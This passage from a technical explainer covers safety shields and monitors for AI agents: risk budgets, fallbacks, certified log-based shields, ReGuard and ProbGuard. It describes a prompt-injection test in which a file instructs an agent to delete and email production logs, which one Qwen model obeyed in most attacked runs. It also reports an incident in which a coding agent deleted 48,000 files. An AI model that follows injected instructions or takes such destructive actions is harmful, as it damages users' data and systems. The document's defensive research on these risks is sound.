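2. Take a history and the agent's next choice from a log of its behaviour.
3. Calculate the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause if the shield also permitted that choice after that history.
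4. Keep the new permission if this probability is within the limit, and discard it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

The order of the log matters, because an unimportant permission granted early can use up the allowance for a useful one later. The shield can also learn while the agent works, but it must wait until each run ends to add permissions. If it added them during a run, an agent in the coin-toss task would get permission for harm in whichever state it reached, and the total probability of harm would again be 100%.

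### What the shields permitted in simulation

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a power-management problem, two drone deliveries and a slippery corridor with a pit. The table shows the drone results at a 20% limit for an agent that ignores safety. "Permitted" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Small map: harm | Small map: permitted | Large map: harm | Large map: permitted |
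|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| δ-shield (additive) | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The additive δ-shield limits the difference between Q and V instead of their ratio. The original would permit no risk in these tasks because V starts at zero. On the large map, the additive version stayed within the limit and permitted more than the guaranteed shields, but on the small map it did nothing. With a 5% limit on the large map, an agent acting at random caused harm 10.1% of the time under it. The pessimistic shield was safe but no more useful than permitting only the safest actions.

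The shields built from logs used most of the allowance without exceeding it, but they can restrict an agent more than necessary. A more cautious agent on the small map had only a 1.4% chance of causing harm without any shield, yet the log-based shield still overrode about 15% of its choices under the 20% limit, even after a million steps of data. For the agent that acted at random on that map, the log added nothing to the safest-actions shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. A version that ignores history and grants permissions for each state did better there, but it permitted only 23.9% of choices on the small map for the agent in the table.

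### Holding back enough risk for the fallback

In an MDP some action is always the safest, so a shield with a risk budget always has an action to fall back on. But it can reach a point where even the safest action would exceed the allowed probability of harm.

The three-step task shows how. Let q be the allowance, meaning the highest probability of harm still acceptable from the present state onwards. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, recommend subtracting only the immediate risk of each action and then adjusting for the fact that no harm occurred. If the immediate risk is r, the new allowance is

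q′ = (q − r) / (1 − r).

| Step | Allowance | Risk if the agent is careful from now on | Risk if it acts quickly now | Quick action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 19% | Permitted |
| 2 | 11.1% | 10% | 19% | Refused |
| 3 | 11.1% | 10% | No choice | None available |

The total is 19%, which is within the limit. Suppose instead that the shield compares the allowance only with an action's immediate risk. At step 2, the quick action's 10% risk is within the 11.1% allowance, so the shield permits it. At step 3, the allowance is down to 1.2%, but even the safest action carries a 10% risk. The shield can still take that action, but doing so brings the total to 27.1%. The shield lost its last adequate fallback at step 2, when it permitted the quick action without reserving 10% for the final step.

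When an action can lead to several states, the shield has to divide the allowance among them. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent propose the division along with its action. The shield accepts the proposal if

Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q(s), and q(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every possible next state s′.

The condition on the sum keeps the average allowance from growing, and the other condition ensures that each state's allowance covers its safest continuation. A harmful state has V = 1. If q(s) is at least V(s), the agent can always take the safest action and give each next state an allowance of exactly V(s′), because those values average to V(s). The next state then also starts with a sufficient allowance, which gives recursive feasibility again, this time by reserving risk instead of storing a plan.

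The impossibility proof does not rule out this scheme, because the agent gives the shield information about the branches the shield does not see. In the coin-toss task, an agent that intends harm only in A has to assign 100% to A and 0% to B before the toss, and the shield then enforces that division. A designer could not simply add this scheme to a language-model agent, because the agent would have to propose a sensible division before every action.

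RECREG avoids the extra choice by fixing an allowance εₜ for each step t. The shield permits an action if the probability of harm from taking it and then following a backup policy is below εₜ. Otherwise, the shield uses the backup policy's action. Goodall and Belardinelli claim that the probability of harm over the whole task stays within its limit if the εₜ add up to no more than that limit and following the backup policy from the start would also stay within it.

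Those conditions are not quite enough to keep the total risk within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% over two steps, with a 5% risk allowed at each. The first step carries a 9% risk whatever the agent does, and the second offers a quick action with a 4% risk or a careful one with no risk. The backup policy alone would cause harm 9% of the time, so both conditions hold. The shield permits the quick action at the second step because 4% is below 5%, and the total risk becomes 9% + 0.91 × 4% = 12.6%. To keep within the limit, the εₜ must add up to no more than the limit minus the backup policy's own risk, which is 1% in this example. If the backup policy has no risk, the original conditions are enough.

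Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an equal split also tends to be too cautious. With a 10% limit over 100 steps, the shield would block any action with a 0.2% risk, even if the rest of the task were harmless. Still, RECREG earned more reward than the 2025 shield on all four simulated tasks they used to compare them. They attribute this to the older shield giving the agent a larger set of choices, which makes learning harder.

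All these reserves depend on knowing the probabilities. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits expected harm and learns by trial and error the lowest level achievable. If the remaining allowance falls below that estimate, the shield takes only the action it estimates to be safest, and how far it might exceed the limit depends on how accurate the estimate is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each probability from samples and reserves enough for the worst values in the range. In its simulations, shields that used single best estimates often broke the limit when data was scarce, while the robust shields stayed within it. With very few samples, though, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit even at the start.

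A designer should also base the reserve on the fallback the shield will actually use, because V(s) assumes the best possible one. Suppose the limit is 5% and the fallback is to hand the case to a person, which still ends in harm 2% of the time. The shield then has to reserve 2% at every point, even if a perfect response would carry no risk, which leaves about 3% for the agent's own actions. Once the agent has used that, the shield has to hand the rest of the task to a person.

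## Building a shield for an agent that uses software tools

A risk budget is useful only if the designer can estimate how likely each action is to cause harm. Engineers can derive much of this from physics when the agent is a robot, but no equation describes what happens when a language model deletes a file or changes a permission. Software agents do leave logs, and Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, use these logs to build a shield with a certified limit on the probability of harm and a fallback of halting. Two other shields for language-model agents, ReGuard and ProbGuard, handle the fallback differently.

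### A shield computed from logs

Baheri and Wei's method has six steps:

1. The designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, such as whether it can write to the production folder and whether a person has confirmed the change. The answers together form the state s. Four facts give at most 16 states, however long the agent's transcript becomes.
2. The designer lists the types of tool call, such as read, write and delete. One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. For every state and action, the designer also lists each state that could follow.
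3. For each pair of state and action, a program counts how often each listed state followed in the first n logged uses.
4. The program surrounds each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities that the data cannot rule out.
5. It computes the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause within T tool calls if the true probabilities were the worst ones in those sets.
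6. If the result exceeds the risk budget ε, the program forbids one action in one state and computes the result again. It repeats this until the result is within budget.

The designer has to fix n before looking at the logs, because the number of times an agent uses a tool can depend on the results. For example, an agent that stops using a tool after its first failure leaves a short and unusually bad record. The program therefore ignores any uses after the first n. If the log contains fewer than n uses, the confidence set includes every probability distribution over the listed outcomes, even one in which harm is certain.

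Otherwise, the size of the confidence set is given by a radius β, the largest permitted sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities:

β(s, a) = √[ (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ].

Here k is the number of states that could follow, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one confidence set does not contain the true value. If only one state can follow, the radius is zero because there is nothing to estimate.

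Suppose n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%. Then β is 0.064. One outcome gains whatever probability the other loses, so the worst case can shift half of β, or 3.2 percentage points, towards the more dangerous outcome. If harm is a listed outcome that never occurred in 4,000 uses, the program must still treat it as 3.2% likely. An exact binomial bound with the same allowance for 100 pairs would give about 0.19%, so the formula is very cautious about rare harm.

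Step 5 works backwards from the end of the task. Let D(s) be the actions the shield permits in state s, C(s, a) the confidence set, and V̄ₖ(s) the worst-case probability of harm with k calls left. Then

V̄₀(s) = 1 if s is harmful, and 0 otherwise,

V̄ₖ(s) = the maximum, over a in D(s) and p in C(s, a), of Σ p(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

We calculate V̄ for the most dangerous permitted behaviour, whereas we calculated V(s) in the previous section for the safest. V̄ is always 1 in a harmful state and 0 after a halt.

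With confidence 1 − δ, any agent that starts in s₀ and takes only permitted actions has a probability of at most V̄_T(s₀) of causing harm within T calls. This bound holds even if the agent is trying to cause harm, so an operator can replace the language model without recomputing the certificate. But the guarantee applies to each task separately, so a risk budget of 5% allows an average of five harmful tasks a day if the agent performs 100.

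The program forbids the actions whose removal most reduces risk relative to how often a competent agent would need them. It also favors choices that keep the goal reachable, and it never forbids HALT. In the worst case the shield permits only HALT, and because Baheri and Wei assume that halting is safe, that shield has a certified risk of zero. The procedure therefore always produces a certified shield, though it may be useless.

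### Results on a grid and in a file-system sandbox

Baheri and Wei first tested the method in a setting where they could calculate the true risk. An agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid from one corner to the opposite one within 16 moves, avoiding a harmful 3 × 3 block in the middle. Each move had a 16% chance of slipping. The budget was 10%. Without a shield, the worst possible agent would almost certainly end up in the block.

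They drew 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each set.

| Logged episodes per set | Sets in which the true risk was within both certificate and budget | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

If the certificate failed for 5% of log sets, the most that δ allows, the probability of 100 successes in a row would be only 0.6%, so the method is evidently more cautious than it has to be. The true risk rose with more data because smaller confidence sets let the shield permit more actions. Ignoring the surplus uses also made the shield more restrictive. In one test with 12,000 episodes, it forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used every sample.

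The second test used a simulated file system, in which the agent had to get confirmation for a change and then write it to a production folder. The agent could cause harm either by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent never caused either kind of harm.

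| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian ranges | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses the confidence sets described above | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

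The first shield gave the harmful outcomes a probability of zero because they never appeared in the logs, so it wrongly certified the system as perfectly safe and forbade nothing. The confidence sets avoid this error by allowing that an untried action could lead to any outcome on the designer's list. Forbidding about 4 of the 96 pairs was enough to block both routes to harm. The scripted agent succeeded in 99% of episodes with every shield, since it never needed the forbidden actions.

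Baheri and Wei then tested the shield on seven agents: the scripted one, and three sizes of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each at two randomness settings. If a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and prompted the model again. After four blocked calls in a row, it halted the task. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

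Without the shield, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% across agents. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm, which puts each agent's rate of harm below 2% and the average rate below 0.29% by the usual 95% bound. This was expected, because the shield had removed both routes to harm in the sandbox. The tests confirm that the blocking worked with live language models, but they cannot reveal a route that the designer forgot to model.

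The shield's effect on task success differed across the three models. The 7B model at its less random setting caused harm by following the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked only the injected deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3B model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Without the shield, it usually changed the permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and asked for another action, the model often went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. It could not have done this if the shield had halted at the first blocked call. At the same setting, the 1.5B model proposed the forbidden permission change at the start of every episode and never succeeded, with or without the shield.

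*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explains why no one could have predicted the 3B result from an unshielded agent's logs. When blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, those logs may not show how much the shield will reduce the agent's usefulness. Baheri and Wei's bound on harm avoids this problem because it applies to every agent, but to learn the success rate, an operator has to run the agent with the shield in place.

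### What the designer has to get right

The certificate's guarantee holds only if the designer lists every possible outcome, and even extensive normal logging may not reveal an omission. Including impossible outcomes only makes the shield more cautious.

An incident in September 2026 shows how such an omission could happen. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one. A shield that judged a deletion by the folder named in the command would record it as harmless if that folder were temporary. To cover this case, the designer would need to include in the state whether the folder contains links that lead outside it, and have a program check this before each deletion.

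The chosen facts must also include everything in the history that affects what happens next. If the state does not record whether a person has confirmed a change, the same write can be harmless in one run and harmful in another. Baheri and Wei tested whether the outcome of an action still depended on the previous state. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test found a dependence in 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data, but it found none with the full set of facts.

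However, a clean result only weakly supports the certificate. If the history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the worst-case risk can rise by up to Tη/2. On the grid, the largest measured difference was 0.14, no more than chance would produce. But if a difference of that size were real, the formula would allow an increase of 16 × 0.14 / 2 = 1.12, or more than 100%. To keep the increase below one percentage point, η would have to be below 0.00125, far too small for this test to detect. Baheri and Wei acknowledge that the test can disprove a choice of facts but can never certify one.

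### If halting can fail

The certificate also assumes that halting is possible and safe in every state. Both simulations are built so that this is true, so the experiments do not test it. Outside a simulation, a halt can leave a payment half finished or a service without an operator.

Let q be the probability that a halt ends in harm. A shield that permits only HALT then has a risk of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

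Baheri and Wei assume that q is zero, so a shield that allows only HALT meets any budget, and their procedure always succeeds. If q is 2% and the budget is 1%, even that shield is over budget. A certified shield is therefore no longer guaranteed when the budget is below q.

A shield of Baheri and Wei's type cannot have a certified risk below q, because it permits HALT in every state and its certificate has to cover the worst agent, including one that halts immediately. A shield that didn't permit HALT in every state might get below q, but only if the agent had some other action safer than halting.

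An existing certificate is simple to repair because an agent can halt only once per task, so the certified risk rises by at most q. One of the grid shields had a certified risk of 7.2% against a budget of 10%, so it could tolerate a q of up to 2.8%. The shield in the file-system sandbox had a certified risk of zero against a budget of 5%, so it could tolerate a q of up to 5%.

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that does not guarantee that a running call can be stopped. An agent's software can ask a server to cancel a request, but the server may ignore this if the request cannot be cancelled, and the message may arrive after the work is done. *Cancellation*, part of the protocol's documentation for its Ruby developer kit, adds that the kit does not forcibly end a running tool, so the tool has to check for a cancellation and stop itself. A halt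 can therefore work perfectly between two calls but may have no effect if it arrives during a long deletion.

There may also be little time to intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* identifies the agent in the September incident as Anthropic's Claude Code, though it describes the deletion as alleged. At that rate, about 470 files per second, a person who took ten seconds to press stop would have lost some 4,700 files, so a shield has to block such a command before it starts.

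Ray analyses blocking in a similar way to Baheri and Wei. In the basic model, a blocked action has no outside effect, which Ray says leaves out delays, retries and changes to the agent's memory. Within that model, Ray proves that a gate which only allows or blocks actions cannot enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate cannot force a confirmation after it allows a payment, and blocking the payment interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. The same problem affects a transfer between two banks, where the agent has to make the deposit after the withdrawal.

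In practice, q depends on the state. It may be nearly zero while an agent is reading files and close to one between the withdrawal and the deposit. A designer could estimate q(s) for each state and use that estimate in the recursion instead of assuming zero. The program would then forbid actions that lead to states where halting is dangerous, unless those states offered a better fallback, such as completing the transfer.

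Estimating q(s), the probability that a halt in state s ends unsafely, takes deliberate tests because ordinary logs contain few halts. If 300 independent test halts in a state all end safely, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that q(s) is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 halts, all ending safely. The tests also have to include the conditions where halts are most likely to fail, such as an overloaded server.

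### ReGuard learns the monitor and the fallback together

*From Refusal to Recovery* presents ReGuard, the shield from the shopping-cart example. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate how far from harm the agent will remain if it takes a proposed action and then does its best to stay safe. If this estimate, Q, is positive, ReGuard lets the action through. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest Q, rather than relying on halting.

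Let ℓ(s′) be the margin in the next state, meaning the distance to harm, which is negative once harm has occurred. The basic training rule is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′) },

where z is the model's internal representation of the situation, z′ is the next one, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is 0.99. With γ so close to 1, Q is roughly the smallest margin along the best available path. If an action leaves a car 2 metres from an obstacle, but even the best steering afterwards would clip it by 10 centimetres, Q comes out slightly negative and ReGuard blocks the action now.

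Pandya and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that moved at constant speed past two obstacles. The model received the scene as text and chose between steering left, steering right or going straight. For this task, they extended the training rule to reward reaching the far side of the road section as well as avoiding obstacles. The table compares ReGuard with other ways of choosing every steering action.

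| Model choosing the actions | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy trained on another language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Even the filter given exact positions failed in 13.2% of runs, so failure was probably unavoidable from some starting states. ReGuard performed fairly close to that filter despite working from text. The general-purpose models had no training for the task, so the comparison with them is better evidence for the value of training on consequences than for any general advantage of ReGuard.

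On the shopping site, ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. Three unshielded Llama models each did so for four or five. With only eight carts, a difference of two or three could easily be chance. But GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may already be able to recover in a familiar setting. Training ReGuard for this task took 150 hours on a single graphics card, so it makes sense to test a general model first.

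The most useful experiment for the design of fallbacks paired a good recovery policy with a poor monitor. The recovery policy had learned from the filter with exact positions and reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The monitor was a version of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, which Pandya and colleagues had retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a collision. When the monitor handed over to this policy only after detecting danger, the success rate was not much better than with no shield. By the time a collision was one step away, even an expert driver often could not prevent it. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate when its fallback was to stop, but only because the simulation ended at that moment, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

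ReGuard's own monitor has a different weakness. It often approves actions from which ReGuard's fallback cannot recover. Pandya and colleagues tested the monitor by letting each proposed action happen and then using the fallback to see whether it could avoid harm. The monitor had approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback succeeded, but also 44% of those after which it failed.

The monitor's estimates agreed almost perfectly with those of the filter with exact positions. This suggests that ReGuard is good at judging whether a skilled driver could still escape, but that its own fallback is less skilled than that driver. In the notation used earlier, its monitor approximates the safe set S, when it should approximate the smaller set S_b from which its own fallback b works. A designer could require Q to exceed some positive threshold instead of zero, and choose that threshold by running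 the fallback in simulation. This would make the shield intervene earlier and more often.

*From Refusal to Recovery* states that ReGuard, like most systems based on deep learning, has no formal safety guarantee, although methods exist for deriving one after training. Training requires a simulator that reliably detects whether harm occurred, and few such simulators exist for offices, hospitals or company networks. A designer who changes the definition of harm has to retrain the shield.

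A fallback can also fail if it relies on a person who does not carry it out. In another test, a language model played a human driver and ReGuard could only give it spoken-style advice, although Pandya and colleagues had told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in advance. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% when the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent. An agent that hands a case to a person has the same problem, because the person may ignore a correct recommendation.

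### ProbGuard predicts harm but leaves the response open

ProbGuard addresses the late alarms that made the short-sighted monitor useless. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use yes-or-no facts to describe the state, as Baheri and Wei do, but they estimate how a particular agent usually behaves instead of what the worst agent could do. From recorded runs, ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from each state to each other state:

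P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ counts the recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ counts all moves out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has recorded it. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from now on, and issues a warning if this chance is below a threshold θ.

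For example, suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It turns on the stove and is then asked to fetch a parcel. If robots in this state usually go on to break this rule, ProbGuard can warn the robot as it leaves the kitchen.

Wang and colleagues tested the warnings in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. ProbGuard gave a warning before the collision or violation in all seven. The table shows how early the warnings came and the share of safe scenarios in which ProbGuard raised a false alarm.

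| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

ProbGuard detected every violation in advance, but some warnings left too little time to act. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for one calculation in this setting. One collision warning came 0.34 seconds ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres in that time but needs about 14 metres to stop, even under hard braking. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

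For the household tasks, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the agent and compared two responses to a warning. One stopped the agent, and the other added a description of the danger to its prompt and let it reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
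| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the middle thresholds, asking the agent to reconsider was a better compromise than stopping it. At θ = 0.5, stopping the agent led to more unsafe outcomes and fewer completed tasks. But about one task in seven still ended unsafely after a prompt to reconsider, because the agent could ignore the prompt. Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented most of the harm by ending nearly nine tasks in ten before completion.

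The figures for stopping may also be too favourable, because a robot that stops in the hallway leaves the stove on and somebody still has to turn it off. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of response to whoever builds the agent, and suggest halting, asking a person or calling a planner. ProbGuard does not check whether any of these responses would work from the current state.

To choose a fallback, the shield needs the probability of harm after each available response. A model of the agent's usual behaviour does not contain this information, and a better estimate of the agent's overall chance of staying safe would not supply it. Suppose a robot has a 40% chance of staying safe in two different states. In one, it is next to the stove but often fails to turn it off, so almost any fallback would work. In the other, it has already left, and the only way to prevent a fire is a remote switch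 that works 40% of the time. The same warning would appear in both states.

The estimates are also rough because Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. They calculate that estimating the relevant probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. Even then, if the estimated chance of staying safe were 95%, the true chance could be 85%, which is below the strictest threshold they tested. They present the experiments as evidence that the warnings are useful and do not claim a guarantee at this sample size.

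### Three assumptions about the fallback

The three shields differ most in what they assume about the action that replaces a rejected one.

| | Baheri and Wei | ReGuard | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Halt and hand over to a person | An action learned in training | Chosen by the agent's builder |
| Assumption about it | Always available and always safe | The monitor can predict when it will work | None stated |
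| Evidence that it works | True by construction in the simulations | Direct tests, in which the monitor missed 44% of failures | Results for stopping and reconsidering in household tasks |
| Guarantee | A limit on the risk of harm, with a chosen confidence | None | None with 30 runs |
| What the designer must supply | Logs of normal work and a complete list of outcomes | A simulator that reports harm | Recorded runs of the agent and a definition of harm |
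| If the operator changes the agent's model | The certificate stays valid | The same shield worked with three models | Someone should record new runs |

Baheri and Wei offer the strongest guarantee, but it depends entirely on a fallback they did not test. Of the three, only ReGuard's developers measured whether the monitor could predict when its own fallback would fail, and they found a serious weakness. That result should not count against ReGuard in the comparison, since the same test might well expose weaknesses in the others.

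All the language models in these experiments are old as of December 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 and the Llama models date from 2024, and GPT-5 from August 2025. Newer models would probably complete more tasks and need fewer interventions. Baheri and Wei's certificate would still apply to them because it covers any agent, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a route to harm that the designer did not model. An attacker who studies the shield could also look for such routes.

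For a new tool-using agent, Baheri and Wei's method is the most practical starting point. It needs no simulator, and computing a shield for problems of this size takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. The designer should replace the single HALT action with the fallbacks the system has, such as completing a transfer, switching to read-only mode or stopping, and test each one in every state where the shield might need it. The shield can then forbid any action that could lead to a state where none of the tested fallbacks is safe enough. A ProbGuard-style warning could run alongside this check and give the agent a chance to correct itself early, since a false alarm would add only an extra prompt.

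## Setting the safety margin when disturbances are heavy-tailed

Logs of an agent's ordinary work rarely contain the largest disturbances it will meet. The largest future disturbance is often only slightly bigger than the largest on record, so this gap matters little. But sometimes it is many times bigger, and a safety margin that looks generous compared with the logged disturbances is far too small.

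### Heavy tails and the tail index

A disturbance w is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare only slowly, as a power of their size. For large x,

P(|w| > x) ≈ C / x^α,

where C sets the scale and α is the tail index. (The full definition also lets C change slowly with x.) With α = 3, a disturbance of twice the size is about 2³ = 8 times rarer. A normal distribution has much thinner tails. Under it, a disturbance above eight standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one above four.

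A smaller tail index α means more frequent extremes. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from records does not converge as more data comes in, and it jumps whenever a new extreme occurs. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and a single event can exceed the sum of all earlier ones.

### The cost of assuming a normal distribution

The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom resembles a normal curve near its centre but has a tail index of 3. If x is measured in standard deviations, the chance of a disturbance above x is

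P(w > x) = [arctan(1/x) − x/(1 + x²)] / π.

Suppose a designer wants at most 1 failure in 1,000 and assumes a normal distribution, which gives a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. If the disturbance actually follows the Student-t distribution with the same variance, the true failure rate is (0.3130 − 0.2929) / π = 0.0064, or 6.4 in 1,000. The table repeats the calculation for other targets, with margins in standard deviations.

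| Target failure rate | Margin under the normal assumption | True failure rate | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.3% | 1.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.4% | 2.62 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.64% | 5.90 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.26% | 27.7 |

A margin that assumes normally distributed disturbances fails about 260 times as often as intended when the target failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but it is wider than necessary when the target is 5%. A designer who tested the assumption by counting common violations would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

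The monitor for the agent that manages a foreign-currency balance kept a margin of 0.5 million dollars, or two standard deviations, to limit breaches to 2.3% of minutes if payments were normally distributed. If payments instead followed a Student-t distribution with the same variance, breaches would occur in 2.0% of minutes, so the monitor would appear to work. But the chance of more than 1 million dollars arriving in one minute, which leaves the agent with no permitted trades, would rise from 0.0032% to 0.31%. If the agent always held as much as the monitor permits, it would run out of permitted trades about once every five and a half hours instead of once every three weeks.

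### A margin based on the tail index

*Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (Ye and Tang, 2026) derives a margin that requires neither a known distribution nor a finite variance. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The controller plans a path as if there were no disturbances, and keeps that path far enough from the limit to allow for the difference between the planned and actual paths.

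They first show that linear feedback changes the scale of the gap's tail but never its index. In the currency example, the correction described earlier closes half of the gap each minute, so a payment from j minutes ago has shrunk to 0.5ʲ of its size. With α = 3, the chance that it still exceeds a given high level is 0.125ʲ times the chance for a new payment. Adding these factors over all past payments gives 1 + 0.125 + 0.016 + … ≈ 1.14, so large gaps are about 14% more frequent than equally large single payments. Without any correction, they would be 12 times as frequent as such payments after 12 minutes. The correction makes large gaps much less frequent, but a gap of twice the size is still only 8 times rarer because α is still 3.

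We can add the probabilities because one large shock dominates a heavy-tailed sum. When two heavy-tailed payments have a very large total, one of them is almost always very large and the other ordinary. If the payments were normally distributed, a total of eight standard deviations would most likely come from two payments of about four each.

Let S be the scale of the gap's tail on the side of the limit, so that the chance of a gap above z is about S / z^α. For an allowed failure rate ε, the margin is then

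m ≈ (S/ε)^(1/α).

Making failures ten times rarer multiplies the margin by 10^(1/α), where α is the tail index of the disturbances. That factor is 2.2 when α is 3, 3.2 when α is 2, and 10 when α is 1. The formula becomes exact only as the allowed failure probability ε approaches zero, so it is more accurate for rare failures than for common ones. The designer can calculate the margin in advance, and the controller solves the same kind of planning problem as in ordinary model predictive control.

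### Estimating the index from exceedances

To estimate α, Ye and Tang choose a high threshold λ and look only at the disturbances above it. For a high enough threshold, the amount y by which a disturbance exceeds λ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

A standard fitting procedure gives ξ and σ, and the index is 1/ξ. If h is the share of records above the threshold, the margin against a single disturbance is

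m = λ + (σ/ξ) × [(h/ε)^ξ − 1].

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 recorded payments exceed 1 million dollars, and the fit gives ξ = 1/3 and σ = 0.4 million. The margin is 3.1 million for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 14.9 million for 1 in 100,000. Under the fitted curve, one payment in 10,000 exceeds about 6.8 million, so the stricter margin is probably far larger than any recorded payment.

Extrapolating this far is risky. With 200 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09. If ξ were 0.43 instead of 0.33, with σ unchanged, the index would be 2.3 and the two margins would be 3.4 million and 24.5 million. This change in ξ, about one standard error, barely affects the first margin but adds almost 10 million to the second.

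The fit can also show that the method is unnecessary. If the estimated index keeps growing or doesn't settle, Ye and Tang recommend treating the disturbance as light-tailed and using a conventional margin.

### Margins from variance, scenarios and conformal prediction

Priore, Oishi and Petersen planned satellite manoeuvres under heavy-tailed disturbances in *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances* (2022). They assumed a Student-t distribution with known parameters, so they didn't need to estimate the tail, but their result depends on the distribution and parameters they chose. Three other approaches don't assume a specific distribution.

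A designer who knows only the variance can use Cantelli's inequality, which gives a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. This margin holds for every distribution with that variance, so it is usually far too wide. The table compares it with the margin that the Student-t disturbance requires. The last column gives the minimum number of records needed to produce a margin with conformal prediction.

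| Target failure rate | Margin needed | Margin from variance alone | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 9.9 | 99 |
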